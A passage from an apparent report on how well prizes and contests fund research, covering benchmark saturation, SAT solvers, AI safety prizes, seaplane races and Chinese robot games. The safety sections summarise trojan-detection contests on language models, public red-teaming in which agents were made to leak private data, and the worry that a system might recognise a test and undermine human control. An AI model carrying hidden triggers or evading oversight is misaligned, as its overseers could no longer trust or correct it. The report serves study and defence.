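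index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. Anything from 0.7 up counts as high saturation.

The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which they did to stop very large tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 81% and the fifth 79% on a test with 500 questions, they treat the test as having about 22 questions, and the index is 0.97. The usual formula gives 0.53, which is only moderate. When they switched to the usual formula, 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, although the order of the tests changed little. The index can also be high whether models have reached a test's ceiling or are stuck together well below it.

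The comparison between tests is therefore more reliable than the total. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, though the effect of age alone was not statistically significant. Tests with hidden answers were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample contained only four tests with hidden answers.

SWE-bench Verified shows how short a test's useful life can be. The test, in which models try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, became a standard measure soon after OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to the Chinese edition, OpenAI's *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026). OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models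 often failed and found faulty checks that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

That is about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If a model could never pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the apparent plateau was close to the highest score that could be earned without cheating. OpenAI also found that models had learned from the problems and their solutions during training. This is a cruder problem than the tuning that Roelofs and colleagues looked for, and their mild findings do not rule it out.

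Even when a test's tasks stay the same, the conditions for running it can change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page reporting the research group's own results, labels the test "Flawed" and warns that in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Part of any rise in scores after that date may come from the new scaffold.

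Harder puzzles can delay saturation, but not always for long. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI among the tests that had long stayed unsaturated. Its second version lasted only two annual contests before teams passed the target score.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that scores near the ceiling can also mean that models have mastered the task, if the test measures the right thing. Mastery largely explains CASP's flat scores for single proteins since 2022. A funder needs to know why scores have levelled off. The obvious way to keep a contest informative is to make it harder, but that brings back rule drift.

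### Rerunning the old winners

If organisers keep the winning programs, they can change the test every year and still compare winners from different years by running them all on the same problems and computers.

Researchers have done this for SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are both true. Real formulas can have millions of variables, and engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. The field has held regular competitions since 2002, in which solvers try to settle as many formulas as possible within a time limit.

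*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. The old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, ran on a server bought in 2019, and the new ones, from 2016 to 2019, ran on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number that the three solvers in each group solved, and the number that at least one of them solved.

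| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Old solvers, at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| New solvers, at least one | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer averaged 94, compared with 80 for old software on the new one. Both scored 124 on the other measure. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

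The gains from new hardware and new software also depended on each other. From an average of 53 formulas solved, the new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. About half of the total gain therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on the new computer. One likely reason is that programmers tune modern solvers to modern machines. The 2019 competition winner solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the other two new solvers each solved more.

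Fichte and colleagues partly acknowledge a serious flaw in the experiment when they say that they did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus". They found that one old solver, zChaff, had declared a formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, although every other solver they list except Grasp, also an old one, had shown it to be unsatisfiable. The experiment counted such errors as successes, which made the old solvers look better than they were, so software probably contributed more than the published figures suggest.

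In a larger test, Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers on one type of computer, after repairing the old code. The solvers included most competition winners since 2002 and two from the 1990s. The test used 2,000 problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers solved more problems from every competition, with minor exceptions. Progress was slow in most years but jumped every three to five years, for example after the introduction of programs that simplify a formula before solving it.

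After two decades of yearly SAT competitions, prominent researchers still maintained that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost 20 years. The yearly results could not refute this claim, because in recent years at least 75% of each competition's problems have been new.

Rerunning the solvers on old and new problems also tests for overfitting. Developers tune solvers on problems from earlier competitions, which gives new solvers an unfair advantage on them. But the developers of the 2022 winner could not have tuned it to the 2022 problems and are unlikely to have tuned it to those from 2002, so the steady improvement across all six sets looks genuine. Biere and colleagues point out that they compete in or organise the competitions, and so have an interest in showing that solvers improve. They have published the solvers and data, so others can check the results.

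The method works only if somebody keeps the code. Early competitions did not require contestants to publish their code, and the source code of one important solver seems to be lost. Fichte and colleagues compare the search for 20-year-old programs to "digging through a burnt library". An organiser can avoid most of this searching by requiring every winner to deposit source code that needs few other programs to run.

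Robots are harder to preserve, but a league that uses identical machines could still run last year's champion software against this year's. That would give RoboCup something like the rating scale its founders admired in chess.

### What a single final can measure

A one-off final avoids some of these problems because it compares entries only with each other, or with a fixed goal, on the same day. In the Higgs boson contest on Kaggle, the leader on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings to raise its public score, and fell to eighth on the hidden data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that later analysts drew repeated random samples from the test data to check how reliable the final ranking was. They found that first place was clear, and that second and third could have changed places but were clearly ahead of fourth. A single final with enough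 test cases can thus identify the best entry, but it cannot show how fast the field is improving.

Physical contests are much less precise because each machine gets only a few attempts. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues could measure a program's accuracy to within about one percentage point. If a robot succeeds in all of three independent trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. After a single successful run, it could be as low as 5%. A buyer therefore needs many more runs to learn whether a winning machine is reliable.

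The test itself also limits the conclusions that scores can support. Mendrik and Aylward (2021), in *A Framework for Challenge Design*, divide contests in medical image analysis into two kinds. An "insight" contest explores which methods look promising on a selected set of scans. A "deployment" contest tests whether a method solves the problem in practice, which requires a large random sample of the scans that hospitals produce. They think that most contests in their field were insight contests, because representative scans with reliable diagnoses are expensive, and that people often read the rankings as if they came from a deployment contest. Other researchers had found that small changes in the data could drastically reorder those rankings.

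Mendrik and Aylward suggest leaving deployment contests open after the deadline so that new methods can take the same test. When the entries are software, the sponsor of a one-off challenge can do this cheaply and would get a record of scores over several years without paying for another final. The sponsor would have to keep the answers hidden and the test large. Once the leading scores bunched together, it would also have to add new cases and run the earlier winners on them.

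## What the comparison implies for funding AI safety research

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions. Funders have tried prizes in this field since 2017, nearly all of them far smaller than the XPRIZEs. Every prize needs a result that a judge can check, and many safety problems do not have one.

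### Goals a judge can check

Judges can verify a failure much more easily than safety. If a contestant gets an AI agent to disclose a patient's medical records, judges can confirm it from the conversation log. If a thousand contestants try this and fail, the agent may be secure, or they may all have missed the same weakness. A contest can therefore pay people for finding failures but not for proving that none remain.

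Organisers can also plant a fault in a model and ask contestants to find it. Because the organisers know the answer in advance, as CASP's do, they can run a blind test. Other problems have a numerical answer, such as a small network's average output over all its inputs.

The questions that worry safety researchers most are harder to turn into a contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks, for example, whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent system would undermine human control. Running the system on a huge number of test inputs may not settle this, because it may recognise a trap. (The Center is a Californian non-profit with no connection to the ARC Prize.)

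| Problem | What a judge can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an AI agent to break its rules | Whether the agent did the forbidden thing | Whether attacks nobody tried would work |
| Finding a fault that the organiser planted | Whether the entry identifies the fault | Whether the method finds faults nobody planted |
| Estimating a network's average output | The size of the error | Whether the method works on networks in real use |
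| Getting a model to report what it knows | Whether somebody can find a counterexample to the proposal | Whether an undiscovered counterexample exists |
| Keeping advanced AI under human control | The quality of the argument | The answer itself |

### Prizes for ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows. In its standard example, an AI predicts what a security camera guarding a diamond will show. A thief could steal the diamond and make the footage look normal, but the AI's internal calculations might still reflect the theft. The Center wanted a way to train a second model, called the reporter, to answer questions honestly from those calculations. But a reporter can do just as well in training by giving the answers a person would believe after watching the footage.

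The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the Center's published counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for a promising new idea. One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a false picture, faster on each attempt, until the switch is too quick for the camera to catch. An honest reporter keeps answering that the diamond is gone, while one that repeats human beliefs suddenly changes its answer. The Center replied that the AI's own calculations might change abruptly too. If it describes the world in sentences, for instance, adding "not" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter could be the one whose answers seem erratic.

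The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It gave 32 proposals prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

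The contest brought a modest return in new ideas. But the Center also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and one participant later wrote that most of the value came from seeing the Center's method of proposal and counterexample in action. To judge that benefit, a funder would need to know how many contestants went on to work in the field.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* lists a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes. *Inverse Scaling (2023)* reports 99 submissions over two rounds and 11 winners. In one winning task, a model had to give a famous quotation a different ending, and the larger models were more likely to repeat the original ending.

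All 11 winners received third prizes of $5,000, so the organisers paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 on offer. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* explains that no entry revealed a problem robust and major enough for the grand prize. The winning datasets are public, and the paper found that most of the trends held across several families of models. However, several trends reversed in models trained with much more computing, and another reversed in GPT-4, on a task in which a model judges whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome.

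Essay contests are even further from having a checkable goal. In its AI Worldviews Contest, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500 for essays on the risks and timing of advanced AI. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, outside the contest rules, for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, so the award went to a group it was funding anyway.

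### A series that lost its entrants

The AI Alignment Prize ran four times between November 2017 and December 2018. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, paid for it. Researchers could submit almost any written work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew more entries than its organizers had hoped for, and they tripled the planned $5,000 payout (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev again paid more than they had promised. The third round had only 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and they ended the prize after the fourth (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*).

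| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The simple contest model predicts that a shrinking field will attract newcomers, because each entrant's share of the prize grows. In this case, entries fell by three quarters even though the average payment rose more than fivefold. The model assumes equal teams, and these were probably far from equal. In the comments on the final announcement, one researcher suggested that beginners gave up after seeing how polished the winning entries were, and recalled feeling this way in the second round.

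The discussion also includes rare first-hand evidence on whether the prize created new work. One former follower of the contest thought the winners were mostly people who would have done their research anyway. Another contributor believed every winner was already working on alignment or had the financial freedom to do so. But one winner had developed an entry alongside coursework, in five to ten spare hours a week, and another researcher said an essay would have appeared much later, or not at all, without the prize. These are only a few recollections, but they suggest that a prize for the best recent work mostly goes to established researchers.

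One organiser thought the prize money was too small to motivate good research and that prestige would work better, but did not know how to create prestige. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest, also lists the organisers' time as a bottleneck. Some contributors wanted the prize to run longer, because researchers will plan around a reward only if they trust that it will still exist when they finish. One suggested holding it every two years. The organiser came to favour flat payments for study and mentoring, though others pointed out that experienced mentors were also scarce.

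### Planted faults

A trojan is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used image classifiers. Contestants greatly improved on the organisers' baseline methods, but at most 18 teams entered the detection track, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

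The 2023 edition moved to language models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward, with 188 and 121 participants in the two detection contests and 128 in one of the contests on attacking models. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in one language model. They scored contestants on whether a submitted phrase produced the hidden behaviour and on recall, or how closely the submissions matched the real triggers.

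Contestants did well on the first measure and badly on recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a best recall of about 0.16, roughly what a simple method achieved by sampling sentences similar to the examples provided. Teams could force the planted output without discovering what the organisers had planted. If the contest had scored only the first measure, it would have looked like a success.

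The tasks also changed too much for the scores to show a trend. A 2023 contest at another conference, ICLR, asked teams to repair image classifiers, and a later competition by the European Space Agency used models that forecast time series. The variety did let these contests explore different parts of the problem.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, kept a continuing leaderboard for trojan detectors. Contestants submitted working software, so the test team could run further experiments on the entries. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests of how overfitted the detectors were and how well they worked on "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. The tests on natural trojans matter more to a safety funder, since a developer looking for a hidden fault will not have a list of planted ones.

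### Breaking AI agents in public

The largest safety contests pay members of the public to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs them on an online platform called the Arena. Its Agent Red Teaming Challenge, backed by the UK government's AI Security Institute, offered about $170,000 in the spring of 2025.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty, for example by getting an agent to disclose private data. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A model's robustness had little to do with its size or general ability.

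The researchers turned the strongest attacks into a test they could run on later models. This test can show whether developers have dealt with known attacks, and it avoids the trojan contests' problem of rules that changed over time. But a developer can train a model to resist those attacks without making it resistant to new ones. A funder therefore needs both a fixed set of attacks and new attackers, and the reason to repeat the contest is to bring in new attackers.

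### Contests in 2026

The Alignment Research Center returned to prizes in 2026 with a contest that a computer can score. Contestants receive the weights of a small, randomly initialized neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs. They are scored on mean squared error and must stay within a compute limit. The Center described its earlier prizes as more educational or less central to its work.

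A contestant can run the network on many inputs and average the results. The Center hopes for methods that instead calculate the answer from the network's structure, because sampling will miss very rare dangerous behaviour. It allowed any method but expected structural ones to win. In Phase 1, which offered $50,000, variations on sampling tended to do best. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced another $100,000 and a wider network with half as many layers, to make structural methods more competitive. The winners were due in November.

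A single contest would have ended with the wrong kind of method in first place, and the second phase gave the Center a chance to change the task. But the Center also learned from the sampling result that structural methods were further behind than it had expected.

The contest was less successful at spreading what the best teams had learned. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the methods, cites one entrant's count of 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 had beaten that entrant's own, and nearly all of the 864 had no public explanation. The leaders had published nothing. According to the survey, prizes for scores encourage teams to keep their methods to themselves, while prizes for contributions encourage them to publish.

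The Center set aside a fifth of the prize money in each phase, $10,000 in the first and $20,000 in the second, for the best explained algorithmic idea. A firmer solution is to make publication a condition of winning, as the Netflix Prize did. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, required the top ten teams to release their code to appear in the final ranking.

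Contestants in Stanford's competition predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly, without running it. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Each submission is scored on a fresh sample of up to 1,000 unpublished results. The listed rewards are a workshop presentation and authorship of a paper, with no cash.

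The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also closed in the autumn, in October, and asked for technical reports afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) offers the organisers of its accepted competitions a place to publish their analyses.

### Matching the contest to the problem

Contests between attackers and defenders suit a recurring series because both sides adapt. An agent that resists this year's attackers may fail against next year's, and developers keep replacing their models. Contestants need little more than a computer and an account to enter, and experienced attackers can return. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, gave its teams no later contest to prepare for.

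A single large prize suits a theoretical or engineering goal that a funder can write down and an outsider can verify. It could reward a proof of a stated theorem, or an algorithm that beats sampling by a given factor on networks of a given size. None of the safety contests above tested this model properly. The top prizes for eliciting latent knowledge and inverse scaling depended on whether judges found an idea promising or important, so the failure to award either one is little evidence of what a large prize with a fixed threshold could achieve.

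Grants suit problems that researchers cannot yet state precisely, because a grant can pay someone to work out the question, which a contest needs before it can start. Kudymowa and colleagues, in a review commissioned by Open Philanthropy, describe the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges, a health and development programme that funds selected proposals and sometimes offers more money to projects that show results. A safety funder could use the same arrangement while a problem is not yet well defined.

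A problem can also move from grants to prizes. The Alignment Research Center's researchers had studied the same random networks in a paper before turning their question into a contest. Most of the difficult work was finding a version of the question with a measurable answer.

### Side effects, poor measures and cheap entries

Safety contests can also advance the abilities that worry their sponsors. Entrants in the 2023 trojan contest failed to recover most of the planted triggers, but they improved techniques for optimising prompts, which attackers could also use. Similarly, developers can use lists of tasks on which large models do badly, such as the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, to decide what to improve.

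The risk varies by contest. Better averages for random networks will probably do little to help attackers or improve products, while a working attack on a widely used agent is immediately useful to criminals. Organisers can send such attacks to developers first and publish them later, though the delay slows the spread of knowledge that makes a contest worthwhile. The weak link between robustness and general ability in the 2025 agent contest is mildly reassuring because it suggests that robustness work isn't just capability work.

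Contests may also draw effort towards whatever organisers can measure. The Alignment Research Center's question is about highly intelligent systems, but its contest uses small random networks, and methods that work on these may not transfer. A contest on trained networks would be closer to the real problem but harder to run, because contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers, without learning how the networks work. A funder should therefore treat a good score as evidence about the contest task, and pay separately for research on whether the method transfers.

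Low-effort AI-written entries are a bigger threat to contests judged by people. If reading one proposal takes two hours, the 197 proposals from 2022 took about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Ten times as many would take one person about two years. Judges would read less carefully, use AI to sort the entries, or charge an entry fee, and any of these could exclude an unusual idea from an unknown author.

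When a computer scores the entries, organisers can use the scores to filter them. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourage contestants to use language models but require them to disclose that use and to label any explanation they haven't checked. Staff expect to begin with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and may skip an entry that makes dubious claims too confidently. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, cut the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to ten and screens submissions automatically before a person reviews the doubtful cases.

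One contestant wrote that AI tools "did the bulk of the work" on a Phase 1 entry. The Center considers this part of the experiment because it wants to learn how far AI can improve a well-defined score. As entries become easier to produce, a good question with a reliable test becomes more valuable, and judging answers to a vague question takes more work.

### Three ways to spend $5 million

Suppose a funder has $5 million for one safety problem over five years. A new team must spend $200,000 to learn the problem and build its tools before it can compete. The table uses the simple contest model from the start of the report and leaves out judging and administration costs.

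| Use of the money | Teams | Spent on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One $5m prize that somebody is sure to win | 5 | $4.0m |
| One $5m prize that teams think has a 50% chance of being won | 3 | $1.7m |
| Five yearly prizes of $1m, entry cost due every year | 2 | $2.5m |
| Five yearly prizes of $1m, entry cost due once | 5 | $4.0m |
| Grants | Chosen by the funder | $5.0m |

Grants buy the most work in every row, so a prize needs some other advantage to be the better choice. One possible advantage is that contestants choose better approaches than the funder would. Whether that is enough depends heavily on how well the judges can check what the funder wants. If they can score it exactly, a prize that somebody is sure to win does better than grants when the funder would spend less than 80% of the grant money well. If the score captures only half of what matters, the $4.0 million of work is worth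 $2.0 million, and grants do better unless the funder would waste more than 60% of the grant money.

The single prize also draws more spending if winning brings more than cash. If reputation and later contracts were worth an extra $1.25 million to the winner, teams would spend $5 million in total, as much as the grants. If they were worth an extra $5 million, seven teams would spend about $8.6 million in total. Rocket builders and robotics teams could hope for such contracts. Safety researchers may have fewer buyers for their work, and the AI Alignment Prize's organisers could not create the prestige they wanted.

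If teams think the goal has only a 50% chance of being met, as in the second row, they spend just $1.7 million. But half the time the funder keeps the $5 million and can use it for something else, whereas grant money is spent whether or not the goal is met.

In this model, yearly rounds never beat a single guaranteed prize, so any advantage must come from learning between rounds or from results that go out of date. If teams pay the entry cost only once, five rounds match the grants when the shared test makes each year's work about 11% more productive than the last, beyond what grantees would learn from one another. For contests to break AI agents, it may be enough to assume that a result is useful to developers for only a year, because a single final would then inform them for one year and five yearly rounds would inform them for five.

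These assumptions are hard to test in advance, so a funder might divide the money. Five yearly attack contests with $200,000 in prize money each, slightly more than the 2025 challenge offered, would cost $1 million. Another $3 million could go to grants, including some for turning vague questions into measurable ones. The funder could hold the last $1 million for a single prize, and announce it only if the grant-funded research produces a goal worth the money.

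## What competitions reveal about state technology programmes

Governments run technology contests, pay teams to enter them and sometimes forbid their citizens to compete. Much of this is public, but state programmes to develop a technology are often secret. Outside forecasters therefore use contest results to estimate how good a country's technology is and how fast it is improving. The Schneider Trophy, an international seaplane race held between 1913 and 1931, can be used to test this method, because the Second World War showed soon afterwards which countries could build good fighters.

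### From practical seaplanes to pure speed

Jacques Schneider, the son of a French arms manufacturer, announced the Schneider Trophy race in 1912. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Schneider Trophy*, he wanted aircraft that could work reliably from the open sea with a good payload and reasonable range. Entrants had to pass some tests on the water, but the trophy went to the fastest aircraft over a fixed course. Extra range or payload earned them nothing, so designers gradually gave up both. The race became "an outright trial of speed", according to NASA's lecture abstract *THE SCHNEIDER TROPHY*.

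Individuals and private companies entered the first Schneider Trophy races. In 1923 the US Navy sent experienced pilots, a support crew and Curtiss racing biplanes that the government had paid to develop, and won at 177 miles an hour. Private entrants could not match these resources. France and Italy withdrew from the 1924 race, and a British entry sank five weeks before it. The Americans could have won again by flying the course alone, but they cancelled the race.

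In 1926 Benito Mussolini ordered Italy's aircraft industry to win the Schneider Trophy, a seaplane race, "at all costs", and an Italian aircraft won at 246 miles an hour. The British government then paid for new aircraft and supplied Royal Air Force pilots. Britain won in 1927, 1929 and 1931, and three wins in a row let it keep the trophy permanently. No other country managed to bring an aircraft to the last race.

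British ministers had to tell Parliament what the 1929 race cost. According to *HC Deb 15 November 1929 vol 231 c2418W* (1929), in Hansard, the official record of debates, the Air Ministry would have spent at least £100,000 less over two years without the race. A later Hansard entry, *HC Deb 18 March 1931 vol 249 cc2007-8* (1931), puts the cost of the machines and engines for the race at about £230,000, including some ordinary research on fast aircraft. If the two figures cover roughly the same work, up to 57% of the spending would have happened anyway. This is an unusually direct estimate of how much spending a contest added, but it is rough because the ministry said that racing and research were "inextricably mixed up".

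Outsiders had much less reliable figures. *SCHNEIDER CONTEST* (Papers Past), a New Zealand newspaper report from November 1929, cites "well-informed people" who put the cost of that year's victory at £1 million.

### From racers to fighters

The argument that the races proved useful in wartime rests mainly on Britain. Reginald Mitchell, who designed Supermarine's winning seaplanes, later designed the Spitfire. Rolls-Royce developed the R engine in nine months for the 1929 race, and raised its output from 1,900 horsepower to 2,300 by 1931. Smithsonian magazine treats the R as the parent of the Merlin, which powered the Spitfire and the Hurricane. It also credits the races with advances in supercharging, fuel, cooling and streamlining. Motor Sport's *Great British achievements-IV* argued during the war that lessons from the R had "contributed vitally" to the Merlin.

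The Merlin engine's connection to air racing was probably loose. *The Rolls-Royce Merlin Aero Engine* (2010) describes the Merlin as a new military design that Henry Royce began in 1932, and lists developing an older engine, the Kestrel, as the first of his options. The Kestrel itself owed something to racing, because the British government had pressed Rolls-Royce to build an engine that could match the Curtiss D-12, which powered American racing aircraft.

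Mitchell's fast seaplanes did not lead straight to a fast fighter. His Type 224 of 1934 had an open cockpit and fixed landing gear, and the Museum of Flight's *A Short History of the Spitfire* calls its performance "lackluster". He learned from its faults before producing the Spitfire. The historian Jeremy Kinney (2013), in *Great Britain and the Schneider Trophy competition, 1924-1931*, argues that by 1931 the racing technology no longer applied directly to practical aircraft.

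The orders that followed the Schneider Trophy races were a better guide to the war than the races themselves. A forecaster who ranked countries by their race results would have been right about Britain and wrong about Italy. The British Air Ministry ordered a fighter from the man who had designed its racers, while Italy dropped its racing engines. An Italian seaplane built for the 1931 race set a world speed record of 441 miles an hour in 1934, yet by 1941 its designer had to turn to Germany, which had never won the trophy, for a fighter engine. The United States won twice, left after 1926 and fell behind Europe in engines for long-range fighters, and its P-51 Mustang later used the British Merlin.

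### Two half-marathons for robots

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for faster development of products such as humanoid robots, and Beijing now hosts public contests for them. The Associated Press article *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that the winner of the city's second robot half-marathon in April 2026 finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The 2025 winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, and the human record is about 57 minutes.

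The winning time fell by 69%, but two results are not enough to project a trend. If it fell by 69% again, the 2027 winner would finish in under 16 minutes, at an average of 80 km/h. Overcoming air resistance at that speed would take 32 times as much power as in 2026.

A forecaster could instead assume that speed will rise by the same amount again, from 25 km/h to 42, which gives a time of about 30 minutes. Assuming that the time will fall by the same number of minutes again gives an impossible time of minus one hour, although all three methods fit the two known results perfectly.

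The first edition of a contest is also a poor baseline for measuring progress, because many teams are still learning how to finish. The best distance in DARPA's desert race rose almost eighteenfold between 2004 and 2005, a gain that nobody could have repeated.

The Schneider races provide enough results to score the first method. The forecasts in the table assume that winning speed will keep rising at its latest yearly percentage rate.

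| Race | Winner | Winning speed (mph) | Forecast (mph) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | United States | 177 | 180 | +2% |
| 1925 | United States | 233 | 262 | +13% |
| 1926 | Italy | 246 | 266 | +8% |
| 1927 | Britain | 282 | 261 | −7% |
| 1929 | Britain | 329 | 368 | +12% |
| 1931 | Britain | 340 | 384 | +13% |

The forecasts were off by 9% on average, and five of the six were too high, mostly because gains shrank as the aircraft improved. Extrapolation helped a little, since always predicting no change would have been off by 13%. Extrapolation worked tolerably because it projected yearly gains of only 6% to 24%, whereas the robots' speed more than tripled in a year.

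Experts were also wrong about the result at least once. According to Smithsonian magazine, nobody in aviation in early 1926 gave the Italians any chance of winning that year's race, but they won. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know how much Mussolini was prepared to spend.

### What else changed between editions

Beijing also hosts the World Humanoid Robot Games, which had 280 teams in 2025 and 666 in August 2026. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, compares the best results for large robots.

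| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 2.8 times as fast |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times as high |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times as far |

State media reported all of these figures, and the half-marathon's winning time comes from the organiser, a government development zone. Crowds watched both events, so large fabrications are unlikely, but errors are possible. For example, the Global Times credits the high-jump record to a robot called Tianzhuo, while *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, credits it to the sprint winner, Tiangong Ultra.

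The number of teams at the Games rose by 138%, but the number of events rose from 26 to 51, so teams per event went up by only about a fifth. Tiangong Ultra won the half-marathon in 2025, while the top three robots in 2026 all came from the smartphone maker Honor. Part of the fall in the winning time therefore reflects the arrival of a strong new competitor. The sprint is a cleaner comparison because Tiangong Ultra set the best time in both years.

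About 40% of the robots in the 2026 half-marathon steered themselves, and people controlled the rest remotely. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy, so a slower robot that steered itself won the title. The rule added about two minutes to the winning time, which was still 110 minutes faster than in 2025.

Many events at the 2025 Games relied on remote control. The 2026 rules required full autonomy in athletics, except in what People's Daily calls the "100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races". This wording leaves unclear whether the exception covers the ordinary 100 metres, the event with the most publicised record. The rule made the events it covered harder, so the gains in those events probably understate the technical progress.

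A motion-control specialist at the centre that built Tiangong told People's Daily that stronger joints had spread across the industry within a year, and also mentioned better batteries, lighter materials and improved control software. This suggests that suppliers improved as well as individual teams, which is a better sign for the country's industry than one fast robot.

Competition results do not show where a country's technology came from. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, based its most successful four-legged robots on innovations that the US military had helped to fund.

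### Running and useful work

Sprinting fast takes strong joints and good balance, but a factory or an army needs machines that can cooperate, handle objects and recover from mistakes. Only one team completed the 4×100-metre relay at the 2026 Games. It took 4 minutes 11 seconds, more than seven times as long as four sprints at the record pace. A team member explained that large robots following preset paths could easily collide while passing the baton on a track 2.1 metres wide.

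The Games also included 21 events based on real work, in which a remote-controlled run counted only half as much as an autonomous one. The team LinkerBot won one of them by driving 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about one every 17 seconds. In another event, robots had up to 30 minutes to charge three cars in a row. People's Daily doesn't report a failure rate or how long a human worker would take, both of which a factory owner would want to know.

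The founder of Galbot, which won three of these events, told the Global Times that the tasks were much harder than in 2025. Harder tasks may make the contest more useful, but changing them leaves forecasters without a yearly measure of progress in useful work. The organisers also published more than 2,500 hours of training and competition data, which may be a better long-term resource because outside researchers can use it to check what the robots did.

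The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited by Associated Press. Shipments show manufacturing capacity more directly than a race does, but they do not on their own show whether buyers found the robots useful.

### Hacking contests

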